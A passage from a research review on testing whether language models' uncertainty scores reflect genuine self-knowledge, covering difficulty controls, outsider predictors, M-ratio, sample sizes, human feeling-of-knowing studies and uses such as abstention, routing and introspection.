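Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used invented facts. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on half of a set of questions about fictional events, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%. In a separate prompt, they asked the model whether it knew each answer, and they measured how well its replies separated right answers from wrong ones:

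d′ = z(share of yes replies among right answers) − z(share of yes replies among wrong answers)

Here z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so d′ is 0 if yes is equally common in both groups.

After the model had learned the facts, its d′ was only 0.20. Park and colleagues then used ordinary trivia questions to train it to judge its own knowledge, and its d′ on the fictional questions rose to 0.65. These values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.56 and 0.68 if the replies reflect an underlying confidence that is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups.

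If the researchers chose the taught half at random, an outsider could not have told from the questions which ones were taught, so the improvement is good evidence of information about the model. However, the model might recognise a question from its training without detecting whether it can answer it. Teaching the model some questions with useless answers would separate these two abilities.

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that scores can become much worse after a model learns new facts. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of all seven models tested, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but the AUROC of the models' judgements of whether they could answer fell for six of them. The largest drop was from 0.74 to 0.52, for Qwen2.5-3B.

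In a further experiment, they taught Qwen2.5-7B the answers to 5,000 trivia questions and tested several scores on those questions and on 1,000 others.

| Score | Taught questions, before | Taught questions, after | Other questions, before | Other questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of whether it can answer | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
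| Semantic entropy | not reported | 0.54 | not reported | 0.53 |

These results don't show that the scores measured only difficulty. A score that stayed fixed while the model learned would lose some AUROC on the taught questions, but here AUROC also fell close to chance on the other questions. Accuracy on those questions dropped from 67% to 55%, so the training probably disrupted the model more generally. With a gentler method, which corrected only the wrong part of the model's own responses, accuracy on the other questions stayed at 68% and the AUROC of the judgement was 0.60.

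Fu and colleagues improved the judgement by training it on several checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different stages). A question could be answerable at one checkpoint but not at another, so assigning each question a fixed difficulty could not fit all the labels. This training raised the AUROC on the other questions to 0.77. When the model then learned new facts in three rounds, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 for a judgement trained only after the first round, but stayed at about 0.80 for one retrained after each round.

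These AUROCs describe the score at each stage, not how it changed. A more direct test would subtract each question's earlier score from its later one. The AUROC of that change would measure how well it separates questions the model has newly learned to answer from those it still gets wrong.

### Adding an article to the question

Kadavath and colleagues changed what the model could answer without changing the model. They asked a 52-billion-parameter model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and the model's P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. Adding articles also raised the average P(IK) across trivia questions, and shorter articles raised it more.

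The researchers had trained P(IK) only on bare questions, so it evidently responds to more than the question's wording. But an outsider reading the same prompt could make the same prediction, because the article in the prompt contains the answer and makes the question easier for any model that can read it.

The same applies to their experiment with hints for math problems, since an outsider who can follow the mathematics could judge the hints too. P(IK) rose as they revealed more of a correct solution, was lower for incorrect hints than correct ones, and fell when the hint belonged to another problem. To learn something about the model, a researcher could give the same articles to two models and check whether each model's score rises most on the questions where its own accuracy improves most.

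### Holding the success rate fixed

Another approach is to compare questions that the target model answers correctly at the same rate. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, estimated this rate by sampling 20 answers to each of 7,227 trivia questions. They also had Gemma 3 27B answer each question once, judge whether its answer was right, and answer again.

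They trained a probe to predict the model's judgement of its first answer from the hidden state at the line break just after that answer. They then added the probe's score to a regression that already included the success rate, the stated confidence, the answer's probability and the judgement itself. This raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958 for predicting whether the model would change its answer, and from 0.915 to 0.934 for predicting whether the second answer would be right.

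The probe therefore contains information that the success rate does not capture. But an uncertainty score is supposed to predict whether the first answer is correct, and neither outcome measures that. A researcher could apply the same control to first-answer correctness.

The researchers also found that the probe's direction in the hidden states was almost perpendicular to that of a probe for the success rate, and took this as evidence that the signal was not a proxy for question difficulty. This is weaker evidence than the regression, because two perpendicular directions can still produce correlated scores if the features of the hidden states are correlated.

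In another experiment, the researchers kept each question the same and replaced the model's answer. Gemma accepted 31% of plausible wrong answers, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of unrelated ones. All three rates come from the same 1,929 questions, so question difficulty can't explain the differences between them. But another model that knew the right answers could reject the wrong ones just as well.

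What a researcher can conclude from a control like this depends on what it holds fixed.

| Held fixed | What can still raise the AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other models' error rate on the question | The target's performance profile, privileged information, or knowledge of the right answer |
| The target's own success rate on the question | Information about the particular answer, including knowledge of the right one |

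The second control is too strict for a score computed before the answer. P(IK) estimates the model's success rate on a question, so holding that rate fixed removes the variation P(IK) is meant to measure. If the model answers each of two questions correctly half the time, a perfect P(IK) will be 0.5 for both and can't predict which one the model will get right on a given attempt.

For a score computed after the answer, the strictest test is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question, as Lu did. Nothing about the question can then affect the result. Semantic entropy can't pass this test because it has one value for all the answers to a question.

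### Adjusting for difficulty

When neither the model nor the question can be changed, a researcher can adjust the AUROC instead. One method groups the questions by how many reference models miss them and compares only answers within the same group:

adjusted AUROC = Σ (wrong × right × AUROC) / Σ (wrong × right)

Each sum is over the groups, and "wrong" and "right" are the numbers of wrong and right answers in a group. In the two-halves test, this lowers the difficulty score's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50 if the researcher knows exactly which questions are hard.

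In practice, the researcher has to estimate difficulty from a limited number of models. Suppose that, in each half, every reference model has the same error rate as the target and the models' errors are independent. The researcher calls a question hard if most of the reference models miss it. Some questions will end up in the wrong group, and the difficulty score will then separate right answers from wrong ones within the groups.

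Broad groups cause a similar problem even if the researcher measures difficulty perfectly. If the chance of error is spread evenly from 0 to 1, each group still contains easier and harder questions. The table shows the adjusted AUROC in both cases for a score that reflects only difficulty.

| Questions | How the researcher groups them | Adjusted AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves | Results of 1 reference model | 0.74 |
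| Two halves | Majority of 5 reference models | 0.58 |
| Two halves | Majority of 9 reference models | 0.53 |
| Difficulty spread evenly | 2 exact groups | 0.72 |
| Difficulty spread evenly | 5 exact groups | 0.60 |
| Difficulty spread evenly | 10 exact groups | 0.55 |

An adjusted AUROC of 0.58 or 0.60 is therefore not enough to show that a score contains information about the model.

A regression avoids the need for groups:

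log odds of a wrong answer = a + b × difficulty + c × score

If c is clearly above zero, the score contains information that measured difficulty lacks. That information may only be a better estimate of difficulty, so noise in the difficulty measure is just as much of a problem here too. Bao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between groups of four models on HARP. A standard formula for combining measurements, 2r / (1 + r), then gives a reliability of about 0.63 for all eight models together, so roughly a third of the variation in measured difficulty would depend on which models the researcher chose. The regression also assumes that difficulty has a linear effect on the log odds. If the effect is curved, the score may seem to add information when it is only accounting for the curve.

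A placebo test can show how much difficulty remains after the adjustment. The researcher divides the reference models into two groups, uses one to adjust for difficulty, and treats the other group's error rate as an uncertainty score. This placebo contains no information about the target model, so any adjusted AUROC above 0.50 must come from difficulty that the adjustment missed. The real score should at least beat the placebo, but the placebo is a noisy measure of difficulty, so a score that tracked difficulty more precisely could beat it without containing any information about the target model.

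#### Reference models that resemble the target

Adding reference models reduces the noise, but the choice of models matters too. Suppose the target doesn't know a fact because its developer's training text lacks it. If most of the reference models come from the same developer, they will get the question wrong too, and the adjustment will classify the question as difficult. The evaluation will then give no credit to a score that detected the gap.

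This is the opposite of the choice for testing privileged information, where the strictest comparison is with a close relative of the target. One solution is to report the adjusted AUROC twice, once with reference models from other developers and once with the target's relatives included. If it is above chance only in the first case, the score probably reflects something the target shares with its relatives.

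#### Consistency as a second control

Even after difficulty is removed, a score may follow the model's consistency rather than its errors. On MMLU-Pro and the medical questions, Yax and colleagues found that the trained predictions correlated less with accuracy than with consistency, by 0.12 on average.

A researcher can test whether an uncertainty score adds information beyond consistency by comparing the scores of right and wrong answers that have similar consistency. The researcher should report this result separately from the difficulty adjustment, because consistency is a property of the model's own output. A score that fails this test may still contain information about the model.

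### Why the M-ratio does not remove difficulty

Some researchers use measures from psychology that are meant to separate self-monitoring from performance. These measures start from a task with two possible answers, where d′ measures how well a person distinguishes the two. If the person has no preference for either answer, 75% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of 1.35.

A second quantity, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed relationship between confidence and correctness. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) write that a ratio of 1 means confidence captures all the information behind the answers, and a higher ratio means it contains additional information.

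*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes the M-ratio as normalising for task difficulty. The ratio does this for the test as a whole, because d′ depends on overall accuracy, but it uses a single d′ for all the questions, as if they were equally hard.

For example, suppose a model correctly answers 95% of the easy half of a two-choice test and 55% of the hard half. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so its d′ is 1.35. Its confidence is high on every easy question and low on every hard one, so 63% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones have high confidence. An ideal observer facing questions of equal difficulty would need a d′ of about 2.45 to match those percentages, which gives an M-ratio of 1.8. The model appears to monitor itself better than an ideal observer, although its confidence reflects only whether the question is easy or hard.

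The M-ratio may not fully correct for overall accuracy. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends using meta-d′ where possible, but notes that recent work has challenged the view that the M-ratio is independent of task performance and of a general tendency to be confident.

Open-ended questions also don't give the model two answers to choose between, so d′ cannot be computed from that choice. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that treating right and wrong as the two alternatives makes d′ and meta-d′ depend on the same data, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli instead divides the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. The result is 0 if confidence is useless and 1 if it identifies every error. On trivia questions, the result ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 for four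 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

This measure works for any kind of question, but it doesn't adjust for difficulty either. In the original two-halves test, the score that only labels questions easy or hard would reach 0.40, higher than any of Cacioli's four models.

### How many questions a test needs

Many of the differences in these experiments are between 0.01 and 0.05 AUROC, so a test needs enough questions to detect them. For two predictors tested on the same questions, an approximate formula is

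N = 7.85 × 2V(1 − r) / Δ²

N is the number of questions and Δ is the difference to be detected. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. V reflects the random variation in an AUROC. If right and wrong answers are equally common, V is about 0.24 for an AUROC near 0.75 and 0.33 for one near 0.50. r is the correlation between the random variations in the two AUROCs. A researcher can estimate it from a pilot test by repeatedly resampling the questions and recomputing both AUROCs.

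The table shows the numbers needed to detect a difference of 0.03. The last column assumes that the two models disagree on a fifth of the questions.

| Correlation r | All questions, AUROC near 0.75 | Disputed questions, AUROC near 0.50 | Total questions to find that many disputed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,100 | 5,800 | 29,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,100 | 2,900 | 14,500 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 1,200 | 5,800 |

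Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes nine times as many questions as detecting a difference of 0.03. If only a fifth of the answers are wrong, the numbers in the second column roughly double. Xiao and colleagues used about 3,500 questions, and their two large models missed roughly a fifth of them. With a correlation of 0.5, a test of that size could reliably detect a difference of about 0.03, but not the 0.01 that their results suggest.

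### A protocol for testing an uncertainty score

1. Choose the smallest difference that would matter, calculate the number of questions from it, and check a sample of the marks by hand. In an earlier version of Cacioli's study, the automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Correcting this moved Mistral from first to third of the four models. This step doesn't show what a score detects, but it allows a researcher who finds no difference to say how large a difference the test could have missed.

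2. Compare the score with baselines that have no access to the target's states. These should include the error rate of other models on the same questions, a question-only predictor trained on other models' results, and one trained on the target's own results. Difficulty should come from measured results, because Li and colleagues found that models' ratings of difficulty barely predict their own errors. If the score does no better than other models' error rate, its AUROC gives no reason to think it contains anything about the target. If it beats that baseline but not the predictor trained on the target's results, the target's performance profile is enough to explain its success.

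3. Have several models predict one another's errors from the question alone, with the same training data for each target, and calculate the average self-prediction advantage. The outsiders should include a close relative of the target and a more capable model. A clear advantage shows that a model's own states are more useful for predicting its errors than the states of these particular outsiders. If there is no advantage, the target's states offer no practical benefit on this test, though a small amount of privileged information may still be hidden by the questions on which the models agree.

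4. Repeat the comparison on the disagreement subset, for both targets, and report every AUROC as well as the differences. An AUROC clearly above 0.50 for the target's own score suggests that it contains more than generic difficulty. An advantage over the outsider for both targets suggests that each model's states contain something the other's lack. The size of that advantage is unreliable, because the outsider loses points for detecting its own success.

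5. Calculate the adjusted AUROC, together with the placebo and a second result that uses different reference models. If the score clearly beats the placebo, it probably separates right answers from wrong ones among questions that other models find equally hard. It might do so by using the target's performance profile, so this result alone isn't evidence of privileged information.

6. Teach the target a random half of a set of invented facts, and train it on the other half with text that mentions the same names but omits the answers. Then test whether the score separates the two halves better than an outsider that has the questions and the model's earlier results. If it does, the score responds to what this model has learned, and the outsider could not have worked that out from the question. The conclusion covers newly taught facts, and a researcher would need to repeat the test with other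 training methods before extending it to what the model learned in its original training.

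## What would justify saying that a model knows what it knows?

The tests in this protocol support claims of different strength, but researchers often describe those claims in the same words. Liu and colleagues surveyed work on metacognition in language models, meaning a model's ability to monitor and regulate its own processing. They found no agreed definition of the term, and the studies they cite disagree about how much metacognition models have. This section separates five claims that someone might make about an uncertainty score.

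| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The score predicts the model's errors | An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on new questions |
| It predicts them beyond question difficulty | The score still separates right answers from wrong ones among questions that other models find equally hard |
| It predicts them beyond the performance profile | The score adds to a question-only predictor trained on the target's own past results |
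| The model predicts them better than any outsider | A self-prediction advantage over strong outsiders, including close relatives of the target |
| It does so because of the model's own state | The score changes as it should when a researcher changes what the model knows and keeps the question the same |

No experiment can include every possible outsider, so the claim to beat them all is always provisional.

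The claim that a score reflects what the model knows needs evidence beyond a comparison with outside predictors of the model's errors. A score may depend on whether the model has learned a fact even when an outsider can predict errors just as well from how famous the fact is. A model may also predict its own errors better than every outsider tested because it reads the questions better, whatever it knows about the answers.

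### What published claims amount to

An AUROC alone, such as the average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy, supports only the claim that the score predicts errors. Kadavath and colleagues made a stronger claim in their title, that models "(mostly) know what they know". Generic difficulty doesn't fully explain their results on disputed questions, but the performance profile might.

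Seo and colleagues aim to measure "genuine awareness". Their probe beat a predictor trained on the same model's results, so it captured information beyond the model's performance profile, or at least beyond what a small sentence encoder can learn of that profile. The term "awareness" suggests that this extra information concerned the model's own state, but they did not test this by changing what the model knew.

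Xiao and colleagues write that models have "little to no privileged information about their own correctness", meaning that a model can predict its own errors little or no better than an outsider can. A score could still predict errors well, and capture more than question difficulty, without contradicting their results. The main evidence against their claim is the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on disputed factual questions, but they tested only a few outsiders.

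The best evidence about a model's own state comes from experiments that taught models new facts, such as those by Gottesman and Geva and by Park and colleagues, but these experiments lacked a comparison with an outsider.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Some claims of self-knowledge don't fit on this scale, because the tests behind them didn't measure whether the model could predict its own errors. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* and reported an "intrinsic capacity for self-knowledge". Their dataset, SelfAware, contains 2,337 questions with answers in Wikipedia and 1,032 with no definite answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe. They took the second group from websites such as Quora and kept only the questions that all three annotators considered unanswerable.

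A program checked whether each response resembled a list of sentences that express uncertainty. The models' F1 score then measured how well expressions of uncertainty picked out the unanswerable questions. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable, with recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

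GPT-4 reached 0.75 on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 0.85.

Seo and colleagues object that SelfAware's labels do not depend on the model being tested. The dataset labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model and person, however much they know about mountains. A person needs only reading comprehension to identify such questions. These questions have the maximum possible difficulty, since nobody can answer them. A classifier could learn to recognise them without any information about the target model.

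Yin and colleagues also assumed that the models knew enough to answer the answerable questions, because the models had trained on Wikipedia, but GPT-4 answered only 43% of them correctly. If GPT-4 had expressed uncertainty about all the questions it could not answer correctly and no others, it would have flagged every unanswerable question and 57% of the answerable ones. Its recall would have been 1, its precision about 0.43 and its F1 0.61. That F1 is lower than its actual score, so the test would penalise GPT-4 for knowing exactly which answers it would get wrong.

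SelfAware is a useful measure of whether a model avoids giving a definite answer where none exists. But the volunteers did the same sorting task, so their score of 0.85 doesn't measure human self-knowledge either.

### How well people predict their own memory

Psychologists have studied human self-knowledge with designs much closer to those used for uncertainty scores. People who can't recall an answer often have a sense of whether they would recognise it, which psychologists call a feeling of knowing. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) tested whether this feeling predicts a person's memory better than information about other people does.

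They gave 168 students general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of Chile, until each student had failed at least 12. The students then ranked the failed questions by comparing them in twos or threes and choosing the one whose answer they were most likely to recognise. They then took a memory test on the same questions. One group had a multiple-choice test with four options, and another had one with eight. A third group saw each answer for one second and later tried to recall it, and a fourth tried to identify the answer as it flashed on a screen for longer and longer.

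The researchers compared three ways of ranking each student's failed questions. The first was the student's own feeling of knowing. The second was the average feeling of knowing among other people who had failed to recall the same answer. The third was the share of other people who had recalled that answer, which measures question difficulty using people instead of models.

They measured accuracy with gamma, a correlation that compares questions two at a time and ignores ties. It converts to the probability that, of two questions, the student did better on the one ranked higher:

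probability = 0.5 × gamma + 0.5

For a test marked right or wrong, this is the AUROC with tied pairs left out.

| Predictor | Gamma | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's success on the question | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Other people's feelings of knowing | 0.12 | 0.56 |

Other people's results therefore predicted a student's memory better than the student's own feelings did. The difference was significant across all the students combined and in both multiple-choice groups, but not in the other two. The students' own feelings still predicted their memory significantly better than other people's feelings did in three of the four groups.

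Question difficulty was a better predictor than the students' judgements, and random variation in those judgements doesn't seem to explain why. When the researchers repeated 12 of the comparisons, the students gave the same judgement 83% of the time. Most reversals were between questions that were tied or adjacent in the student's ranking, and difficulty was still the better predictor for questions further apart.

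Nelson and colleagues then looked at pairs of similarly difficult questions where the student had recognised only one of the answers. On these pairs, the students' own feelings had a gamma of 0.34, meaning they favoured the question whose answer was recognised with probability 0.67. Difficulty had a gamma of 0.08, indistinguishable from chance. The students had information about their own memory that question difficulty did not contain, even though difficulty was the better predictor overall.

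The students also tended to have similar feelings of knowing about the same questions. A student's ranking correlated at 0.41 with other people's feelings of knowing, more than with the student's own performance, and at only 0.19 with question difficulty. Nelson and colleagues suggest that people might predict their memory better if they took difficulty into account. That may be hard, because in another study they cite, students judged difficulty poorly for questions they could not answer. When the share of people who knew an answer rose by 10 percentage points, the students' estimates rose by only 2.4.

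#### Predicting another person's memory

Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, used people as the outsiders instead of a table of other people's results. They asked 106 people to answer general-knowledge questions and then predict which of the missed answers they would recognise. An observer who had watched each person's attempts also made these predictions, as did a judge who knew almost nothing about the person.

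The people themselves predicted best, followed by the observers and then the judges. Both the people's and the observers' predictions were related to three visible cues: whether the person had given a wrong answer or none, how long the person took before giving up, and how plausible the wrong answer was. An outsider reading a language model's answer also has the first and last of these cues.

*Predicting others' memory performance* (2017) found a similar advantage in three experiments on memory for word pairs. People's predictions of what others would remember were better than chance, but less accurate than their predictions of their own memory. The study attributes the difference mainly to information that outsiders lacked about how each person had processed the words.

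### Would people pass the tests set for models?

People would pass the easier tests. Koriat (1993) describes the usual accuracy of the feeling of knowing as "above chance, though far from perfect". The comparison at similar difficulty shows that this feeling also reflects more than how hard the question is.

None of these studies tested whether people's privileged access goes beyond their performance profile, because no outsider had a record of their earlier results. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a student who knows the capital of Delaware after taking a geography course. An outsider who knew about the course could also predict that the student would know the capital. Nelson and colleagues therefore use "privileged access" for information that other people happen not to have, as distinct from information that others could never have, such as how someone's pain feels. *In-Context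 Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the term for knowing one's own states in a different way from how others know them, with hunger as the example. The memory experiments don't show that people have privileged access in this stronger sense.

People would fail the test of predicting their own errors better than every outsider, since question difficulty alone predicted the students' errors better than the students did. An outside predictor like those of Xiao and colleagues, given thousands of one person's graded answers as well as other people's, would probably do better still.

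However, the students had a harder task than most models. They ranked only questions they had already failed to answer, so they got no credit for knowing that they could answer the others. A model's AUROC usually covers all the questions, including those it answers easily. The students' 0.64 is therefore not directly comparable with models' AUROCs of 0.75 or more.

Some early theories held that people judge whether they know something by directly sensing how strong the memory is. Later researchers have mostly thought that people infer it from cues. On Koriat's account, as Seo and colleagues summarise it, these cues include how much information comes to mind and how easily. A model that inferred its chance of success from how familiar a name was would be doing something similar, and could go wrong in similar ways. A person may feel sure they would recognise an answer because a related but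 irrelevant fact comes to mind, much as a model can give a confident false answer based on a real association.

### Does being outpredicted rule out self-knowledge?

An outsider can predict a model's errors better than the model does and still lack information that the model has. In the test with 100 easy and 100 hard questions, difficulty alone had an AUROC of 0.85, and adding information about the model raised it to 0.90. Suppose this information is a private signal with an AUROC of 0.70 on its own. An outsider who used only difficulty would then predict errors better than a model that used only its private signal, but would lack the signal needed to reach 0.90.

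An outsider who knows only the difficulty beats this signal by 0.15, but adding the signal improves the outsider's prediction to 0.90, so the signal contains information the outsider lacks. Researchers testing whether a model has information about itself should therefore check whether its own score improves the outsider's prediction, as well as which of the two does better alone.

The case for saying that a model knows what it knows is weaker if a probe on the model adds nothing to an outsider's prediction of its errors. Tan and colleagues found this when they combined a probe on Qwen2.5-7B with one on Qwen2.5-72B. The combination predicted the smaller model's errors no better than the Qwen2.5-72B probe did alone.

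*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* sets a standard that human feelings of knowing might fail. It requires introspection to be more reliable than any process that takes no more effort and is available to a third party "without special knowledge of the situation". Looking up a question's difficulty in a table takes almost no effort, and it predicted the students' recognition better than their own feelings of knowing did. Those feelings could then count as introspection only if the table was special knowledge.

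This standard suits the paper's purpose, which is deciding whether to ask a model about itself or use an outside evaluator. It works less well for deciding whether a system has any information about itself, because the result depends on how good the available outside evaluators are.

### What each use requires

#### Declining to answer

A system that declines doubtful questions needs only a score that predicts errors well on its users' questions, whether the score comes from the model's own states or from another model. Xiao and colleagues tested this with the predictor they had trained on eight models' results. They measured coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

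Llama3-70B gets about 22% of MMLU questions wrong, so it has to decline many of them to bring the error rate on those it answers down to 5%. At that error rate, the eight-model predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own confidence did, and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on a single model's results. Someone who wants fewer wrong answers from Llama should therefore use the outside predictor, whether or not Llama knows what it knows.

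The 30.0% gain probably exaggerates the difference between Llama's information and the outside predictor's. Llama's confidence was its untrained P(True), which had an AUROC of only 0.584. Training Llama on its own graded answers raised the AUROC to 0.788, much closer to the outside predictor's 0.849. Much of Llama's disadvantage therefore came from how the researchers obtained its confidence.

AUROC is not enough to set the cut-off, because guaranteeing 5% risk also requires accurate probabilities. Xiao and colleagues' predictor kept its high AUROC when they moved it from exam questions to trivia, but its probabilities differed from the actual share of right answers by 0.105 on average. Adjusting them with 5% of the trivia data reduced the gap to 0.031.

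An overall risk of 5% can also hide a higher risk for one group of questions, such as those about famous people, if the model often answers them confidently but wrongly.

#### Routing a question to another model

Choosing between models requires knowing where their accuracy differs. Suppose model A correctly answers 90 of 100 easy questions and 20 of 100 hard ones, while a more expensive model B correctly answers 95 and 60. Sending the hard questions to B instead of A gains 40 correct answers, while sending the easy ones gains only 5. A difficulty score is enough here, because B's lead is much greater on hard questions.

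Now suppose that B also gets 90% and 20%. Difficulty then gives no reason to prefer either model on any question. The system would need to know, for example, that A is better at science and B at history. An outsider can learn these strengths from past results, so routing doesn't require privileged information. Questions that neither model can answer are a further problem, because they have the highest uncertainty scores but sending them to the other model doesn't help.

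A predictor can therefore have a high AUROC for every model and still be of little use for routing. Xiao and colleagues' predictor, for example, relied little on which model it was predicting. Asking models how confident they are may not help either, since Moran and Whiting found that differences in stated confidence contain almost no information about differences in performance.

The possible gain from routing depends on how often the models disagree. On the financial passages in *FinGREAT*, a perfect router between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would get 456 of 483 right, compared with 448 for either model alone. On the Colombian law questions, a perfect router among the 15 models would gain much more, about 8 percentage points over the best single model.

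#### Claims about honesty

A model is honest about its uncertainty if its statements match its internal state. Honest statements can still be a poor guide to errors. If a model is as certain internally of a false answer as of a true one, "I'm sure" describes its state accurately even when the answer is wrong. On medical questions, Yax and colleagues' trained predictions followed the models' consistency more closely than their accuracy. This makes the predictions less useful as warnings of errors, but closer to honest reports of certainty.

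A company could attach Xiao and colleagues' predictor to Llama and show the predictor's probabilities beside each answer. Users would get better warnings, but they couldn't tell from the probabilities whether Llama was being honest.

Evidence that a model is honest about its confidence therefore has to link its stated confidence to its internal confidence. A researcher could alter the internal confidence, keep the question the same, and check whether the stated confidence changes to match. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues altered the internal confidence of Gemma 3 27B, and the model declined far more questions when they lowered it. They measured the model's decisions to answer, so their result does not establish that its stated confidence would change in the same way.

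#### Claims about introspection

The evidence needed to show that a model introspects depends on how introspection is defined. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires only that a model describe an internal state accurately and that the state cause the description. In its example, a model writes a sentence and then judges whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, is high or low.

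*Privileged Self-Access Matters* objects that this standard would include a person who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer. In the paper's experiments, four models nearly always reported a high sampling temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. They apparently inferred it from the style of the sentence, which any reader could do.

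Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where the labels came from a model's own hidden states. In one, earlier researchers had shown a model labelled sentences, and it learned to predict the labels of new ones. A simple classifier given only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the model processes them, did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues instead based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the hidden states that was unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. The classifier serves the same purpose here as a question-only predictor does in tests of uncertainty scores.

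Changing the hidden states directly avoids this problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests whether a model detects a concept injected into its hidden states. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could infer the injection from its own words.

Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nothing was injected into its hidden states. Four open models often still reported an injection, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection. They may therefore have detected something unusual without recognising that their hidden states had been changed. According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can notice an injection without identifying the concept.

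Singh and colleagues also require that the model represent something about its own states, and even a reliable report of an injection would not be enough to meet this requirement. They point out that a simple rule could print a warning whenever the hidden states became unusually large. The warning would be accurate, and the states would cause it, but the rule would not represent anything about them.

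The same problem applies to stated confidence. A model might have learned to write "I'm not sure" whenever its answer had a low probability. This rule could help users and even give the model an advantage over outsiders. To show that the model also represents itself as guessing, researchers would need an experiment in which such a representation would lead to different statements than the rule alone, and evidence about how the model produces those statements.
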